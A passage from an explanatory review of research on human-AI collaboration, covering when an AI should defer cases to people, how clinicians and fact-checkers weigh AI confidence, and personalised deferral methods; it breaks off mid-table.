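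This is mostly good news for a deferral system, because a confidence cut-off would withhold the uncertain predictions that harmed the radiologists' performance. When Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the work, they assigned most cases either to a radiologist without AI or to the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI. They calculated that many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI if radiologists correctly combined its predictions with their own judgment.

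The evidence is stronger for confident negative predictions than for confident positive ones, which were too rare to give a clear result. The radiologists also saw every prediction, including the uncertain ones. They might have treated the confident predictions differently if the AI had deferred on the rest.

### Confident mistakes in intensive care

Wrong answers that the AI gives instead of deferring are harder to study in ordinary samples, because a good AI makes few of them. For *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) therefore chose cases on which an AI's performance ranged from strong to poor. About 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses reviewed 10 past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked either without AI or with a predicted percentage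 chance that the patient would need emergency attention, notes highlighting relevant vital signs, or both.

A good rating was high for patients who later had an emergency and low for the others. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025), the researchers' own summary of the study, reports that participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. Adding the notes to the percentage made no significant difference.

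A percentage is most misleading when it is very low for a patient about to have an emergency or very high for one who is stable. These predictions also look the most certain, so a cut-off that withheld predictions near 50% would still show them to the nurse. They correspond to the 4.8 wrong answers in the worked example. Deferral reduces the number of misleading predictions a nurse sees, but those that remain may be the most harmful.

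In this study, the AI did poorly on cases that nurses found easy on their own. When shown a misleading prediction, however, participants consistently mistook emergencies for stable patients and the reverse. The clinicians who saw wrong predictions about respiratory failure were also less accurate than they had been without AI. A forecast of team accuracy will therefore be too optimistic if it assumes that people catch the AI's confident errors as often as they solve the same cases unaided.

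Morey and colleagues say that participants did not reliably recognise wrong predictions, and that neither lack of effort nor deliberately leaving the judgment to the AI explains the results. If so, telling people to be careful may not help much. The researchers recommend testing people and AI together and reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly.

The percentages describe changes in concern ratings and can't be converted into a share of errors caught. The 10 cases deliberately included poor AI performance, so an average over them would be a poor guide to performance in a hospital where such mistakes are rare. Nearly all participants were students, although the researchers argue, based on this and other work, that experience does not reliably predict who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

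### Trust after the AI has deferred on other cases

Unlike these experiments, the study of respiratory failure by Jabbour and colleagues compares people who have seen an AI defer with people who have not. It is therefore a partial test of whether people trust an AI's remaining answers more when it defers on some cases. On the predictions that both groups saw, the group whose AI deferred on the others made treatment decisions that were 2 points more accurate.

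A 2-point difference between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. It gives no sign that deferral reduced accuracy by making clinicians careless. Clinicians may still have trusted the AI more, because it was usually right on the shared predictions and following it more often would probably have raised their scores. Accuracy alone can't show whether clinicians trusted the AI more or got better at judging when to trust it.

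Clinicians whose AI deferred also saw far fewer wrong predictions, so any extra trust might have come from the AI's better record rather than from deferral. A better experiment would have three groups judge the same confident answers, some of them wrong. The first group would also see the AI's unsure answers, the second would see it defer on those cases, and the third would never see those cases. A difference between the second and third groups would show the effect of deferral itself.

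Trust can also grow over months of ordinary use, even if the AI never defers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. The radiologists rejected 30% of the embolisms it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year.

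Whether this was an improvement depends on how many of the flags were right. If the AI was nearly always right, radiologists had been rejecting correct flags and learned to stop. If it was right on 80% of its flags, rejecting 12% meant accepting at least 8 wrong flags in every 100. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found no change in patient mortality, but deaths are a coarse measure of diagnostic accuracy. Some radiologists rejected half of the flagged embolisms, while others accepted almost all of them. The same deferral rule could therefore give very different results depending on who was on duty.

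### Learning what the AI's confidence means

People could make better use of the answers the AI does give if they learned how reliable it is at each level of confidence. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn this. They showed 200 participants a brief animation of coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out the answer. Each participant did this 50 times.

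The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning what the confidence scores meant. The AI was right half the time in every version of the task, but the versions differed in which scores went with right answers.

| Version | When the AI was usually right | Participants' accuracy, first 10 trials | Participants' accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Confidence above 50% | 62% | 86% |
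| Overconfident | Confidence above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Confidence above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Confidence below 50% | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first but only 19% by the end. They had, in effect, learned their own cut-off. The reversed version was much harder. In its last 20 trials, 44% of participants were still right no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other versions.

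Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a formula. If the AI reports confidence *c*, the person believes it is right with probability *v*, where

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to its confidence. After each answer, both numbers change in proportion to how surprised the person was. At the start, the average participant had a *b* of 0.60 and a *w* of 0.69, and so believed that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time.

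If the AI reported 90% confidence, a person would at first believe it was right 89% of the time. If the AI was then wrong, the average learning rates for the overconfident version would reduce *b* to 0.19 and *w* to 0.59. The next time the AI reported 90%, the person would believe it was right 82% of the time. In that version, general trust changed more after the AI's mistakes than after its right answers.

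Deferral would give people fewer chances to learn this way. Half of the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong, so a participant saw about 25 mistakes in 50 trials. The deferring AI in the worked example is wrong on 8% of the answers it gives, or about 4 in 50. Even if it claimed to be 99% certain of each answer, it would get 20 in a row right nearly a fifth of the time. People would also see a narrower range of confidence scores, which would make it harder to notice that accuracy varies with confidence.

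Feedback is also slower in practice. The breast-screening records used to test CoDoC included cancers that appeared up to 39 months after screening, and a radiologist who hears about a missed cancer three years later will struggle to connect it with a confidence score. Li and Steyvers' participants also had no judgment of their own to weigh against the AI's, so their task left out the step where the radiologists went wrong.

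### Switching between agreement and correction

Working with an AI may also reduce people's trust in it, even when it deserves that trust. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) starts from evidence that people lose trust in an AI when it contradicts them on cases where they feel confident. An AI trained only to help with the cases people find hard may do badly on the ones they find easy, and people may then ignore it on the hard cases, where they need it.

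In their model, people follow their own judgment on cases where they feel confident. On the rest, the hard cases, they accept the AI's answer with probability *r*, which is 1 minus the share of the confident cases on which the AI disagrees with them. Suppose that on the hard cases the AI is right 80% of the time and the person 50%. If the AI disagrees with the person on 30% of the confident cases, the person accepts 70% of its answers on the hard ones, and the pair gets 71% of those right. If it disagrees on only 10%, the pair gets 77% right, even though the AI's accuracy on the hard cases is still 80%.

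Amin, Yin and Khanna propose training two models, one to agree with people on cases where people are confident and one to be right on cases where people are not. For each case, the system shows the answer of whichever model is more confident. The researchers tested this on photographs of everyday objects, which people recognise easily, and of dog breeds, which people often confuse. People working alone scored 65.1%.

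| AI design | AI alone | Person with AI (simulated) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Model trained to agree with people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Model trained on the cases people find hard | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Single model trained for the pair's accuracy | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Switching between two models | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Switching gave the most accurate pair, 6 points ahead of the standard model. But the switching system was right on 82.6% of the photographs by itself, and adding the person lowered accuracy by 7.5 points, so a designer who cared only about accuracy should let it answer alone. The single model trained for the pair did better on complementarity, because that pair beat both the person and the AI by almost 6 points.

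The researchers simulated these joint decisions instead of having live participants make them. The simulation used earlier data on human accuracy and confidence, and the same rule for trust that had guided the design. The results show that switching helps if people follow that rule, but the simulation didn't test whether they do.

In the simulation, people also never change their minds on cases where they feel confident, so an AI that agrees with their mistakes does no harm. A real person who is confidently wrong might reconsider when an AI disagrees, and an AI trained to agree would remove that chance. An AI that deferred on those cases would avoid the disagreement without endorsing the person's mistakes. An experiment could compare the agreeing AI with the deferring one by measuring how often people then accept its advice on the hard cases.

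## Setting the cut-offs from measured human behaviour

To choose a cut-off, a designer needs to know how accurate people will be on each kind of case once they work with the AI, which records of people working alone can't reliably show. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this accuracy directly. They showed people an AI's probability for each case, recorded how often people were right at each level of probability, and calculated the best cut-offs from the results. They then tested those cut-offs on new participants. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment described in the previous section.)

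### Human accuracy at each level of AI confidence

The task is to classify statements as true or false. Let *x* be the AI's calibrated probability that a statement is true, and let V(*x*) be the chance that a person who has seen *x* classifies the statement correctly. If the AI decides alone, it answers "true" when *x* is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below, so its chance of being right is

max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

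The AI's expected accuracy when it decides alone is max(*x*, 1 − *x*), which is 90% when *x* is 0.9 and 80% when *x* is 0.2. The AI should decide alone where this is greater than V(*x*), and a person should decide where V(*x*) is greater. This is the same comparison of *a* and *h* as before, except that *h* is now the accuracy of a person who has seen the AI's probability.

A person who used the AI's probability *x* well would never score below max(*x*, 1 − *x*), because they could copy the AI whenever their own evidence was weaker. If everyone did this, automation could save work but never raise accuracy. Automation raises accuracy only where people using the AI's probability score lower than they would by copying the AI.

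A designer can estimate V(*x*) from any cases where people saw calibrated probabilities and the right answers are known, including records from an advisory system already in use. If the AI's scores are not calibrated, the designer can first adjust them against known answers.

### The assumption that only the probability matters

The method assumes that the AI's message affects people's accuracy only through the probability it conveys, so the wording must make no difference. People who are shown 70% must be equally accurate whether the AI assigned 70% to every statement or assigned 50% to half of them and 90% to the other half.

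With this assumption, a designer can predict how untested arrangements will perform. For example, if the AI hands over a group of statements without showing its probabilities, and people know only that 57% of the group are true, their accuracy should be V(0.57).

The shape of the curve determines whether hiding the probabilities helps. In the experiment described below, V was 73% at a probability of 0.24 and 79% at 0.81. If a group contained equal numbers of both kinds of statement, showing the probabilities would give an accuracy of 76%. Hiding them would leave people with the group's average probability, 0.525, where V is about 63%. Showing the probabilities is better here because the curve is convex, meaning it bends upwards.

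A curve that bent downwards would favour hiding them. The curve could bend this way if people stopped looking for evidence whenever the AI seemed sure. Agarwal and colleagues cite Dell'Acqua's study of recruiters, in which a less precise AI led to better decisions because the recruiters made more effort.

The assumption holds exactly if the person's evidence is independent of the AI's, given the correct answer, and the person combines the two correctly. It can still hold if people make less effort when the AI is confident, or consistently give too much weight to one source. But as Amin and colleagues point out, it usually fails when the person and the AI draw on the same evidence.

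Suppose a person knows exactly what the AI knows. A group of statements can have an average probability of 50% because the AI gives each one 50%, in which case the person can only guess, or because the AI is correctly certain that half are true and half are false, in which case the person gets them all right. In fact-checking, people's judgments were much closer to being independent of the AI's. Without help, participants' probabilities correlated with the AI's at only 0.20 among false statements and 0.13 among true ones.

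### Fact-checkers and GPT-4o

In July 2024, the researchers recruited 1,501 US adults through Prolific, an online research platform, and asked each to judge 30 statements. They drew the statements from FEVEROUS, a database of claims that annotators wrote from Wikipedia articles and other annotators labelled. Removing unsuitable statements left 41,969, of which 65.4% were true.

Participants saw a statement, the AI's probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They used a slider to give their own probability, and any answer above 50% counted as "true". They then saw the right answer. Each correct classification earned them 35 cents, and more accurate probabilities improved their chance of winning another $20.

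The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. For each statement, the researchers asked it "True or False" and computed a score by comparing the probabilities it assigned to "true" and "false" as the next word. They sorted these scores into 200 bins and replaced each score with the share of statements in its bin that were true. This calibrated the probabilities, and participants learned what calibration meant before they started.

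Participants were right on 73.5% of the statements, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying the AI. But they did much better than the AI where it was unsure and worse where it was confident.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Accuracy if a person sees the probability and decides | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
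| 50% | 50% | 62% | Person |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 65% | 65% | 67% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

The AI and the person were equally accurate when the AI's probability was about 0.33 or 0.69, so these values became the cut-offs. People would decide the statements between these cut-offs, and the AI would decide the rest. The curve was close to convex, which favoured showing people the AI's probability on the statements they decided. The researchers forecast a joint accuracy of 75.1% for this arrangement.

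They forecast 74.8% team accuracy if the AI hid its probabilities on the statements it handed over. Hiding them changes the best cut-offs because people then respond to the group's average probability instead of each statement's own. With hidden probabilities, the AI should keep statements at 0.39 or below and at 0.68 or above. The lower cut-off moves more because V is rising at the group's average of 0.57. Removing low-probability statements raises that average, which makes people slightly more accurate on the rest.

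### Testing the forecasts

The second stage tested five arrangements on 2,000 new participants in September 2024. Each participant judged eight statements under every arrangement, in random order. The researchers had fixed the five arrangements on 20 August, in an amendment to the plan for *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), so they could not choose them after seeing the results.

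| Arrangement | Forecast from stage one | Measured joint accuracy | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20.0 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16.0 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probabilities | 73.2% | 72.5% | 44.6 seconds |
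| People decide everything and see the AI's exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 44.6 seconds |
| People decide everything without AI help | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48.3 seconds |

(The times count statements the AI decided as zero. The 73.5% is the accuracy of stage-one participants, who worked under the same arrangement.)

Dividing the statements achieved complementarity. When the probability was shown, joint accuracy was 1.6 points higher than the AI's alone and 6 points higher than people's alone. The gain over the AI was statistically significant but small. People working alone were only 3.5 points more accurate than someone who answered "true" to everything.

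Most of the benefit came from choosing who decided each statement. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements they received added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance, and the data make a benefit above about 0.7 points unlikely. Hiding the probability reduced human time by a fifth, because the AI decided more statements. A designer who cares about labour as well as accuracy might reasonably prefer to hide it.

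Seeing the AI's probability helped people much more when they had to make every decision, raising their accuracy by about 3.5 points. They did just as well when, instead of the exact probability, they saw 24%, 57% or 81%, the averages for the low, middle and high ranges.

The close forecasts for the top two rows are less impressive than they look. The researchers used the AI's calibrated probabilities to calculate accuracy on the automated statements in both the forecast and the measured result, so only the human part of the forecast could have been wrong.

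The arrangement with three probabilities was a harder test, because people often saw a different number from the AI's original one. Forecasts from the curve were 73% accuracy on the statements marked 24% and 79% on those marked 81%, and people's actual accuracy was 73% and 78%. A designer who assumed that people would do as well as they did without help would have forecast 61% and 74%.

People may respond to how the AI selects their cases even if they never see its probability. The researchers considered an AI that decides only the statements it rates as more than 58% likely to be true and passes the rest to people without showing its probability. People's unaided answers to the passed statements suggest they would be right on 61.2%. The curve implies 65.3%, because people who know that this group contains more false statements than usual would be more inclined to answer "false". The researchers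 did not test this forecast, which also depends on people knowing the share of true statements in their group. Participants in the experiment saw that share on the screen, but in practice a designer would have to tell people the share or let them learn it from feedback.

### Where the assumption failed

The curve's forecast was furthest off for people working without help, at 67.3% accuracy compared with their actual 68.9%. These participants saw 65% beside every statement because that was the share of true statements in the whole pool. The assumption implied that they would be as accurate as people in stage one who saw 65% because the AI had given the statement that probability.

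But the AI was fairly unsure about those stage-one statements, while the whole pool also included many it was confident about. Participants working without help were somewhat more accurate on the statements the AI was confident about. This is a mild form of the overlap Amin and colleagues warn about, in which the same cases are easy for both people and the AI.

The error is small, but it affects the estimated value of AI help. Seeing the AI's probability was forecast to raise people's accuracy by 6.2 points, nearly twice the measured gain. Part of the difference arose instead because people who saw the exact probability scored 1.2 points lower in stage two than in stage one. The stage-two group worked faster and judged more statements under changing conditions, which may have made them less accurate. Together, the stage-one forecasts missed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.01),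 although none missed by more than 1.6 points.

The failure probably does not change which arrangement is best. Agarwal and colleagues show that their preferred division remains optimal under a weaker assumption. This assumption allows the mixture of probabilities behind an average to matter, as long as more precise information never makes people perform worse on average.

The experiment also did not test whether wording matters, because every message was a number. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* gives some reason to think that people respond differently to labels. In it, 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21, and then saw an AI's verdict of "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21". People who were already confident of the same answer hardly changed their estimates, while those who were confident of the opposite answer changed theirs the most. When the verdict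 was "over", people who had already put the chance that the person was over 21 above an estimated threshold of 62% did not change their estimates on average. A designer who replaces "81%" with "likely true" should therefore measure people's accuracy again with the new wording.

### Why people fell short of the confident AI

People can reject a good AI's correct answers because they distrust it or because they trust themselves too much, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two causes. Participants' reported probabilities point to overconfidence. They were wrong 29% of the time when they said a statement was certainly false and 16% of the time when they said it was certainly true.

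The researchers separated the causes by estimating how much weight participants gave to each source. In a simplified version of their model, the person's belief *p* depends on the AI's probability *x* and on *s*, the probability that the person's own evidence supports:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* × log(*x* / (1 − *x*)) + *c* × log(*s* / (1 − *s*))

If half of all statements are true and the two sources are independent, both weights should be 1. The fact-checkers gave the AI slightly too little weight (*b* = 0.8) and their own evidence far too much (*c* = 1.6). The radiologists in the earlier experiment weighted their own evidence roughly correctly (*c* = 0.87) but heavily discounted the AI's (*b* = 0.26).

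Suppose the AI gives a statement an 80% chance of being true, while the person's own evidence supports 27%. The table shows the conclusion each set of weights produces.

| | Weight on the AI | Weight on own evidence | Resulting belief | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 60% | True |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 38% | False |
| Fact-checkers, overconfidence removed | 0.8 | 1 | 53% | True |
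| Fact-checkers, distrust of the AI removed | 1 | 1.6 | 45% | False |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 38% | False |

Fact-checkers and radiologists reach the same wrong answer for different reasons. Showing fact-checkers how often their own research misleads them would change their answer here, but telling them that the AI is reliable would not.

The researchers used a more flexible version of the model to estimate that correcting overconfidence would raise the fact-checkers' accuracy by 1.7 points, correcting their distrust of the AI would raise it by only 0.1, and correcting both would raise it by 2.2. For these estimates, the researchers assumed that all participants combined evidence in the same way, and they did not register this part of the analysis in advance. The simplified formula is also only an approximation, and it described people's reactions in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*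 less well than two alternatives did.

The contrast with Agarwal and colleagues' radiologists may reflect training. The fact-checking researchers suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, whereas amateurs overestimate themselves but are more open to advice. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also used different tasks. Fact-checkers could search for the answer, and finding one relevant page may make someone overconfident. Giving professional and amateur fact-checkers the same statements would test the explanation better.

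People also made less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on statements the AI rated certain to be true than on those it rated 50% likely. This did little damage overall, as seeing the AI's probability lowered the chance that a person's own evidence pointed to the right answer by about 0.1 percentage points on average. The loss was 2.7 percentage points on statements the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true, but these were rare.

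Exaggerating the AI's confidence could counter underweighting, for instance by displaying 100% whenever the AI's probability was at least 75%. If people kept responding to the displayed numbers as before, accuracy when people decide every case would rise to a calculated 74.7%. Once they learned what the numbers meant, it would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% from showing honest probabilities, because the exaggeration removes information. Letting the AI decide the cases it is confident about avoids underweighting in those cases without misleading anyone.

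The simple division of statements between the AI and people also performs nearly as well as a rule that combines their judgements. The researchers fitted a rule that used both the AI's probability and the participant's stated probability, and it reached 75.3%. The simple division reached 74.9%, and it requires no human judgement on the automated statements.

### Why showing the AI's view did no harm

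Several differences could explain why seeing the AI's output harmed people judging the camera-trap photographs but not the fact-checkers. The camera-trap AI displayed an answer, which was wrong on half of the photographs. GPT-4o displayed a calibrated probability, and somebody who sees "52%" has little reason to abandon their own view. The fact-checkers also saw the right answer after every statement, so they could learn how far to trust the probabilities.

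The fact-checkers also had less evidence in common with the AI than the radiologists did. GPT-4o relied on what it had learned in training, while the fact-checkers could search the web, so they had little shared evidence to count twice.

The probability could not help people much either, because V varies only from about 62% to 69% between the two cut-offs, and knowing exactly where a statement falls in that range makes little difference to a person's accuracy. Most of the AI's useful information was about the statements it had already decided.

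### Projecting the division to a stronger AI

If V(*x*) describes people and not a particular AI, a designer can reuse it with a better model, using only the new model's calibrated probabilities. In their August 2026 revision, Agarwal and colleagues did this without new participants, applying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, to a random sample of 5,000 statements.

| AI and how it gave its probability | AI alone | People decide everything and see its probability | Best division | Share handed to people |
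|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, from next-word probabilities | 73.3% | 74.1% | 75.7% | 45.5% |
| GPT-4o, asked to state a probability | 67.5% | 69.9% | 70.7% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, asked to state a probability | 80.4% | 78.3% | 81.1% | 14.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the same with web search | 86.4% | 83.0% | 86.7% | 13.9% |

With Sol and web search, the share of statements handed to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%, and the gain over full automation falls from about 2.3 points to 0.4. The researchers calculated these gains before rounding. The gain falls proportionally more than the share because most of the statements Sol hands over lie near the cut-offs, where people and the AI are almost equally accurate.

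Out of 1,000 statements, people would decide 139 and add about four right answers. At roughly 50 seconds per statement, each extra right answer would take about half an hour of work. If people decided every statement with Sol's help, accuracy would be 3.4 points lower than with Sol alone.

Some of the fall in the share of cases handed to people comes from a change in method. The researchers couldn't easily obtain next-word probabilities from Sol, so they asked it to state a number, and models often round such numbers. Asking GPT-4o in the same way reduced its share to 33.2%. With the same question and no web search, the share still falls substantially, from 33.2% for GPT-4o to 14.2% for Sol. The starting gain of 2.3 points is also a forecast for this sample, but the experiment measured a gain of 1.6 points.

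A more serious doubt is whether the human curve, which dates from 2024, applies to people working with Sol. People were right on 62% of the statements to which GPT-4o gave a 50% chance, but they could look things up and GPT-4o could not. If Sol is still unsure after searching the web, the statement may be obscure or ambiguous, and a person with a search engine may do little better than guess. The gain of 0.4 points would disappear if people were about 3 points less accurate on the statements Sol handed over than the old curve implies. However, people in 2026 may have better tools than the participants had, which would raise their accuracy. New measurements of people working with Sol would show whether the gain holds.

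Errors in the labels make such a small gain even harder to measure. The researchers checked 20 statements where Sol disagreed with the database and found that the label was wrong or ambiguous in 12 and Sol was wrong in eight. If the same proportions held for all of its apparent errors, Sol would be wrong on about 5% of statements instead of 13.6%, although with a sample of only 20 the figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 9%. In a separate check of 50 statements from the database, the researchers disagreed with three labels and had too little information to judge three more. They also used the labels to calibrate Sol's probabilities, so wrong labels could make Sol seem less certain than it should be, so that too many statements would go to people.

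The web-search result may overstate Sol's performance if Sol found the database online, but Sol often disagreed with the labels, which suggests that it did not simply copy them.

The task limits how far these cut-offs apply elsewhere. One curve is enough to describe people's accuracy when there are only two possible answers, but a designer working with ten possible diagnoses would have to measure accuracy across many combinations of ten probabilities. The statements were also politically neutral, and participants earned more by being accurate. People checking claims about a politician they support may resist an AI's probability for reasons unrelated to their evidence, so a designer would need a separate curve for those claims.

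## How the person's skill changes the best deferral rate

The fact-checking experiment used one pair of cut-offs for everybody, so strong and weak fact-checkers received the same share of the statements, although more accurate people should receive a larger share. We can calculate how much larger with the earlier model, in which the AI is calibrated and its confidence is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.

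Suppose a person is right with probability *h* on every case, however confident the AI is. The AI should hand over each case where its confidence is below *h*, and those cases make up 2(*h* − 0.5) of the total. The AI's accuracy on them averages halfway between 0.5 and *h*, so the person's average lead is half of *h* − 0.5. Multiplying the share by the lead gives the gain:

best deferral rate = 2(*h* − 0.5)

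gain over the AI alone = (*h* − 0.5)²

gain over the person alone = (1 − *h*)²

| Person's accuracy | Best deferral rate | Joint accuracy | Gain over the AI alone | Gain over the person alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 76% | 1 point | 16 points |
| 70% | 40% | 79% | 4 points | 9 points |
| 75% | 50% | 81.3% | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| 90% | 80% | 91% | 16 points | 1 point |

The person and the AI together improve most on the better of the two when both are equally accurate, at 75% each. Someone who is right 90% of the time gains only 1 percentage point of accuracy from the AI, although the AI also does a fifth of the work.

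### What a wrong estimate of skill costs

A designer who misjudges the person will set the cut-off in the wrong place. If the cut-off is *c*, then

joint accuracy = 1 − *c*² + (2*c* − 1)*h*

where 1 − *c*² is the AI's contribution from the cases it keeps and the rest is the person's. Suppose the designer takes a 60% person for a 90% one and sets the cut-off at 0.9. The team scores 67%, which is 8 points below the AI alone. With the opposite mistake, a cut-off of 0.6 for a 90% person, the team scores 82% when 91% was possible.

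Both mistakes lower the team's accuracy by 9 points, because the loss is always (*c* − *h*)². Small errors therefore have little effect. Misjudging the person's accuracy by 5 points lowers the team's by a quarter of a point, and misjudging it by 10 lowers the team's by 1 point. But only overestimating the person can make the team less accurate than the AI alone. For the person who is 60% accurate, this happens once the cut-off passes 0.7.

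The same formula gives the accuracy gained by setting a separate cut-off for each person. If half the staff are right 60% of the time and half 80%, a shared cut-off of 0.7 lowers accuracy by 1 point on average compared with separate cut-offs. But the designer has to measure each person's accuracy first. Scores on 20 test cases are so noisy that separate cut-offs based on them would also lose about 1 point, making them no better than the shared one. With 50 test cases, the loss is about 0.4 points. If only 20 are available, setting each cut-off halfway between the person's own score and the group's average reduces the loss to about half a point.

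Tailoring deferral to each person helps more when people differ in which cases they get right. Two doctors with the same average accuracy may get quite different kinds of cases wrong, and identifying those cases takes more than a single accuracy figure for each doctor.

### Fitting the rule to one person

The most direct approach is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of new examples. In *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning*, Raman and Yee (2021) first trained a model on many people's answers to predict when a person would be right. They then fine-tuned it on one person's answers and, as Mozannar and Sontag had done, used the model to fill in missing human answers before training the deferral system.

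Fine-tuning on 100 answers from each of 11 real annotators of the CIFAR-10 photographs brought no consistent improvement when tested on another 100 answers from each. People label about 95% of these photographs correctly, so 100 answers contain only around five mistakes to learn from. Simulated annotators who knew some classes perfectly and guessed at the others were easier to predict, but joint accuracy still did not rise reliably. Fine-tuning did better in a simulation of drivers who slow down by different amounts in rain and darkness. It cut the average trip by 30 seconds, a fifth of the saving possible with full knowledge of each driver's habits.

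Fine-tuning also requires new training for every new person. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) avoids this with meta-learning, which trains a system to adapt to many people so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The deferral rule receives the new case and a sample of the person's past answers, along with the correct answers. A network condenses the sample into a list of numbers that describes the person, and the rule uses this list to decide whether to defer. One version gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new one, so if the new photograph shows a car, the person's record on cars counts most.

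A small simulation by Tailor and colleagues shows the problem with a deferral rule based on the average person. It has three experts, who are right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and a group of cases on which the AI can only guess. The average expert is right 59% of the time, so deferring looks slightly better than guessing. But a rule based on that average gives the worst expert too many cases and the best one too few. If each expert is equally likely to be on duty, deferring all the cases in this group results in 59% accuracy on them. If the AI keeps them when the worst expert is on duty and defers them otherwise, accuracy rises to 75%.

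The larger tests used simulated experts, with 50 to 140 past answers each, on everyday photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions. The adaptive rule's lead shrank as the experts' strengths became more alike. When the system had no past answers from a person, it kept nearly 99% of the cases for the AI, which is sensible if the AI is strong but wastes the skill of an excellent newcomer.

Training a system to adapt its deferrals to each person normally requires many answers from each of the people it is trained on. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, reduced this to as few as 20 per person by using a model to predict the rest. With 100 real answers per simulated expert, and 50 more to adapt to each expert at test time, their two adaptive systems reached about 89% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 photographs. The AI alone scored 76.3%,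 the experts 82%, and a system with one deferral rule for everybody 85.8%. Deferring with a single rule therefore accounted for most of the gain over the AI alone, and adapting to each expert added about 3 points.

They also varied how many of the ten classes the experts knew. Outside those classes, the experts were always wrong.

| Classes the expert knew | Change from the AI alone, one rule for everybody | Change from the AI alone, two adaptive rules |
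|---|---|---|
| 2 | −11.8 points | −3.6 and −0.9 points |
| 5 | −3.8 points | +4.9 and +4.4 points |
| 8 | +9.3 points | +12.7 and +12.9 points |

An ideal rule would never do worse than the AI alone, because it could always leave every case to the AI. The losses in the top row come from systems that deferred to weak experts too often or trained their classifiers badly. Tailoring mattered most with experts of middling skill, where it turned a loss into a gain. However, the test conditions were favourable. Real people's strengths are not perfectly consistent, and Ramgolam and colleagues acknowledge that inconsistent answers in the small starting sample can badly harm their method's performance. They also deliberately chose a weak classifier, because an expert could add little to a modern one.

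*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups annotators who make similar mistakes, such as calling horses deer, and trains one model for each group instead of modelling each person separately. A new user labels a small set of images, 200 in the ten-class tests, and the system assigns the user to the closest group. The user then labels every image and the model combines each label with its own prediction, so the system does not defer. A deferral rule could use the same grouping method.

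In the largest test, with 2,022 users, their labels were 94.0% accurate and the combined answers were 99.3% accurate. The AI alone would have been about 97.1% accurate, so the combined answers beat it by about 2 points. Without the clusters, the combined answers were only 91.1% accurate.

That last figure probably overstates the benefit of grouping. By the researchers' own measure, the two clusters in this test hardly differed (0.01 on a scale where 1 means fully separate), and it is hard to see why such a small difference would produce an 8-point gain. The test labels were also simulated from each real annotator's error rates for each class. A simulated user who mistakes 5% of cats for dogs does so at random, whereas a real one tends to do so when the photo is blurry, which may confuse the AI too. Pitawela and colleagues excluded users who were more accurate than the AI, after finding that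 a pathology expert's accuracy fell from 99.6% to 99.3% with the system's help.

Most of the evidence for personalised deferral therefore comes from simulated people, and the one test here that used real people's own answers found no reliable gain.

### Novices and experts with the same AI

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an earlier experiment on AI advice with 58 players of varying skill from Stall Catchers, an online game that supports Alzheimer's research. Players watch short clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and say whether the blood is flowing or stalled. The participants judged 40 clips alone, practised with an AI's recommendations on another 40, and then judged 40 more with the AI but without feedback. The simulated AI was right on 75% of the clips and never deferred.

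The researchers divided the players into three groups by their accuracy when working alone. The last two columns can be calculated from the published rates of agreement.

| Players | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI | AI's right answers rejected | AI's wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low performers (16) | 51% | 67% | 23% | 36% |
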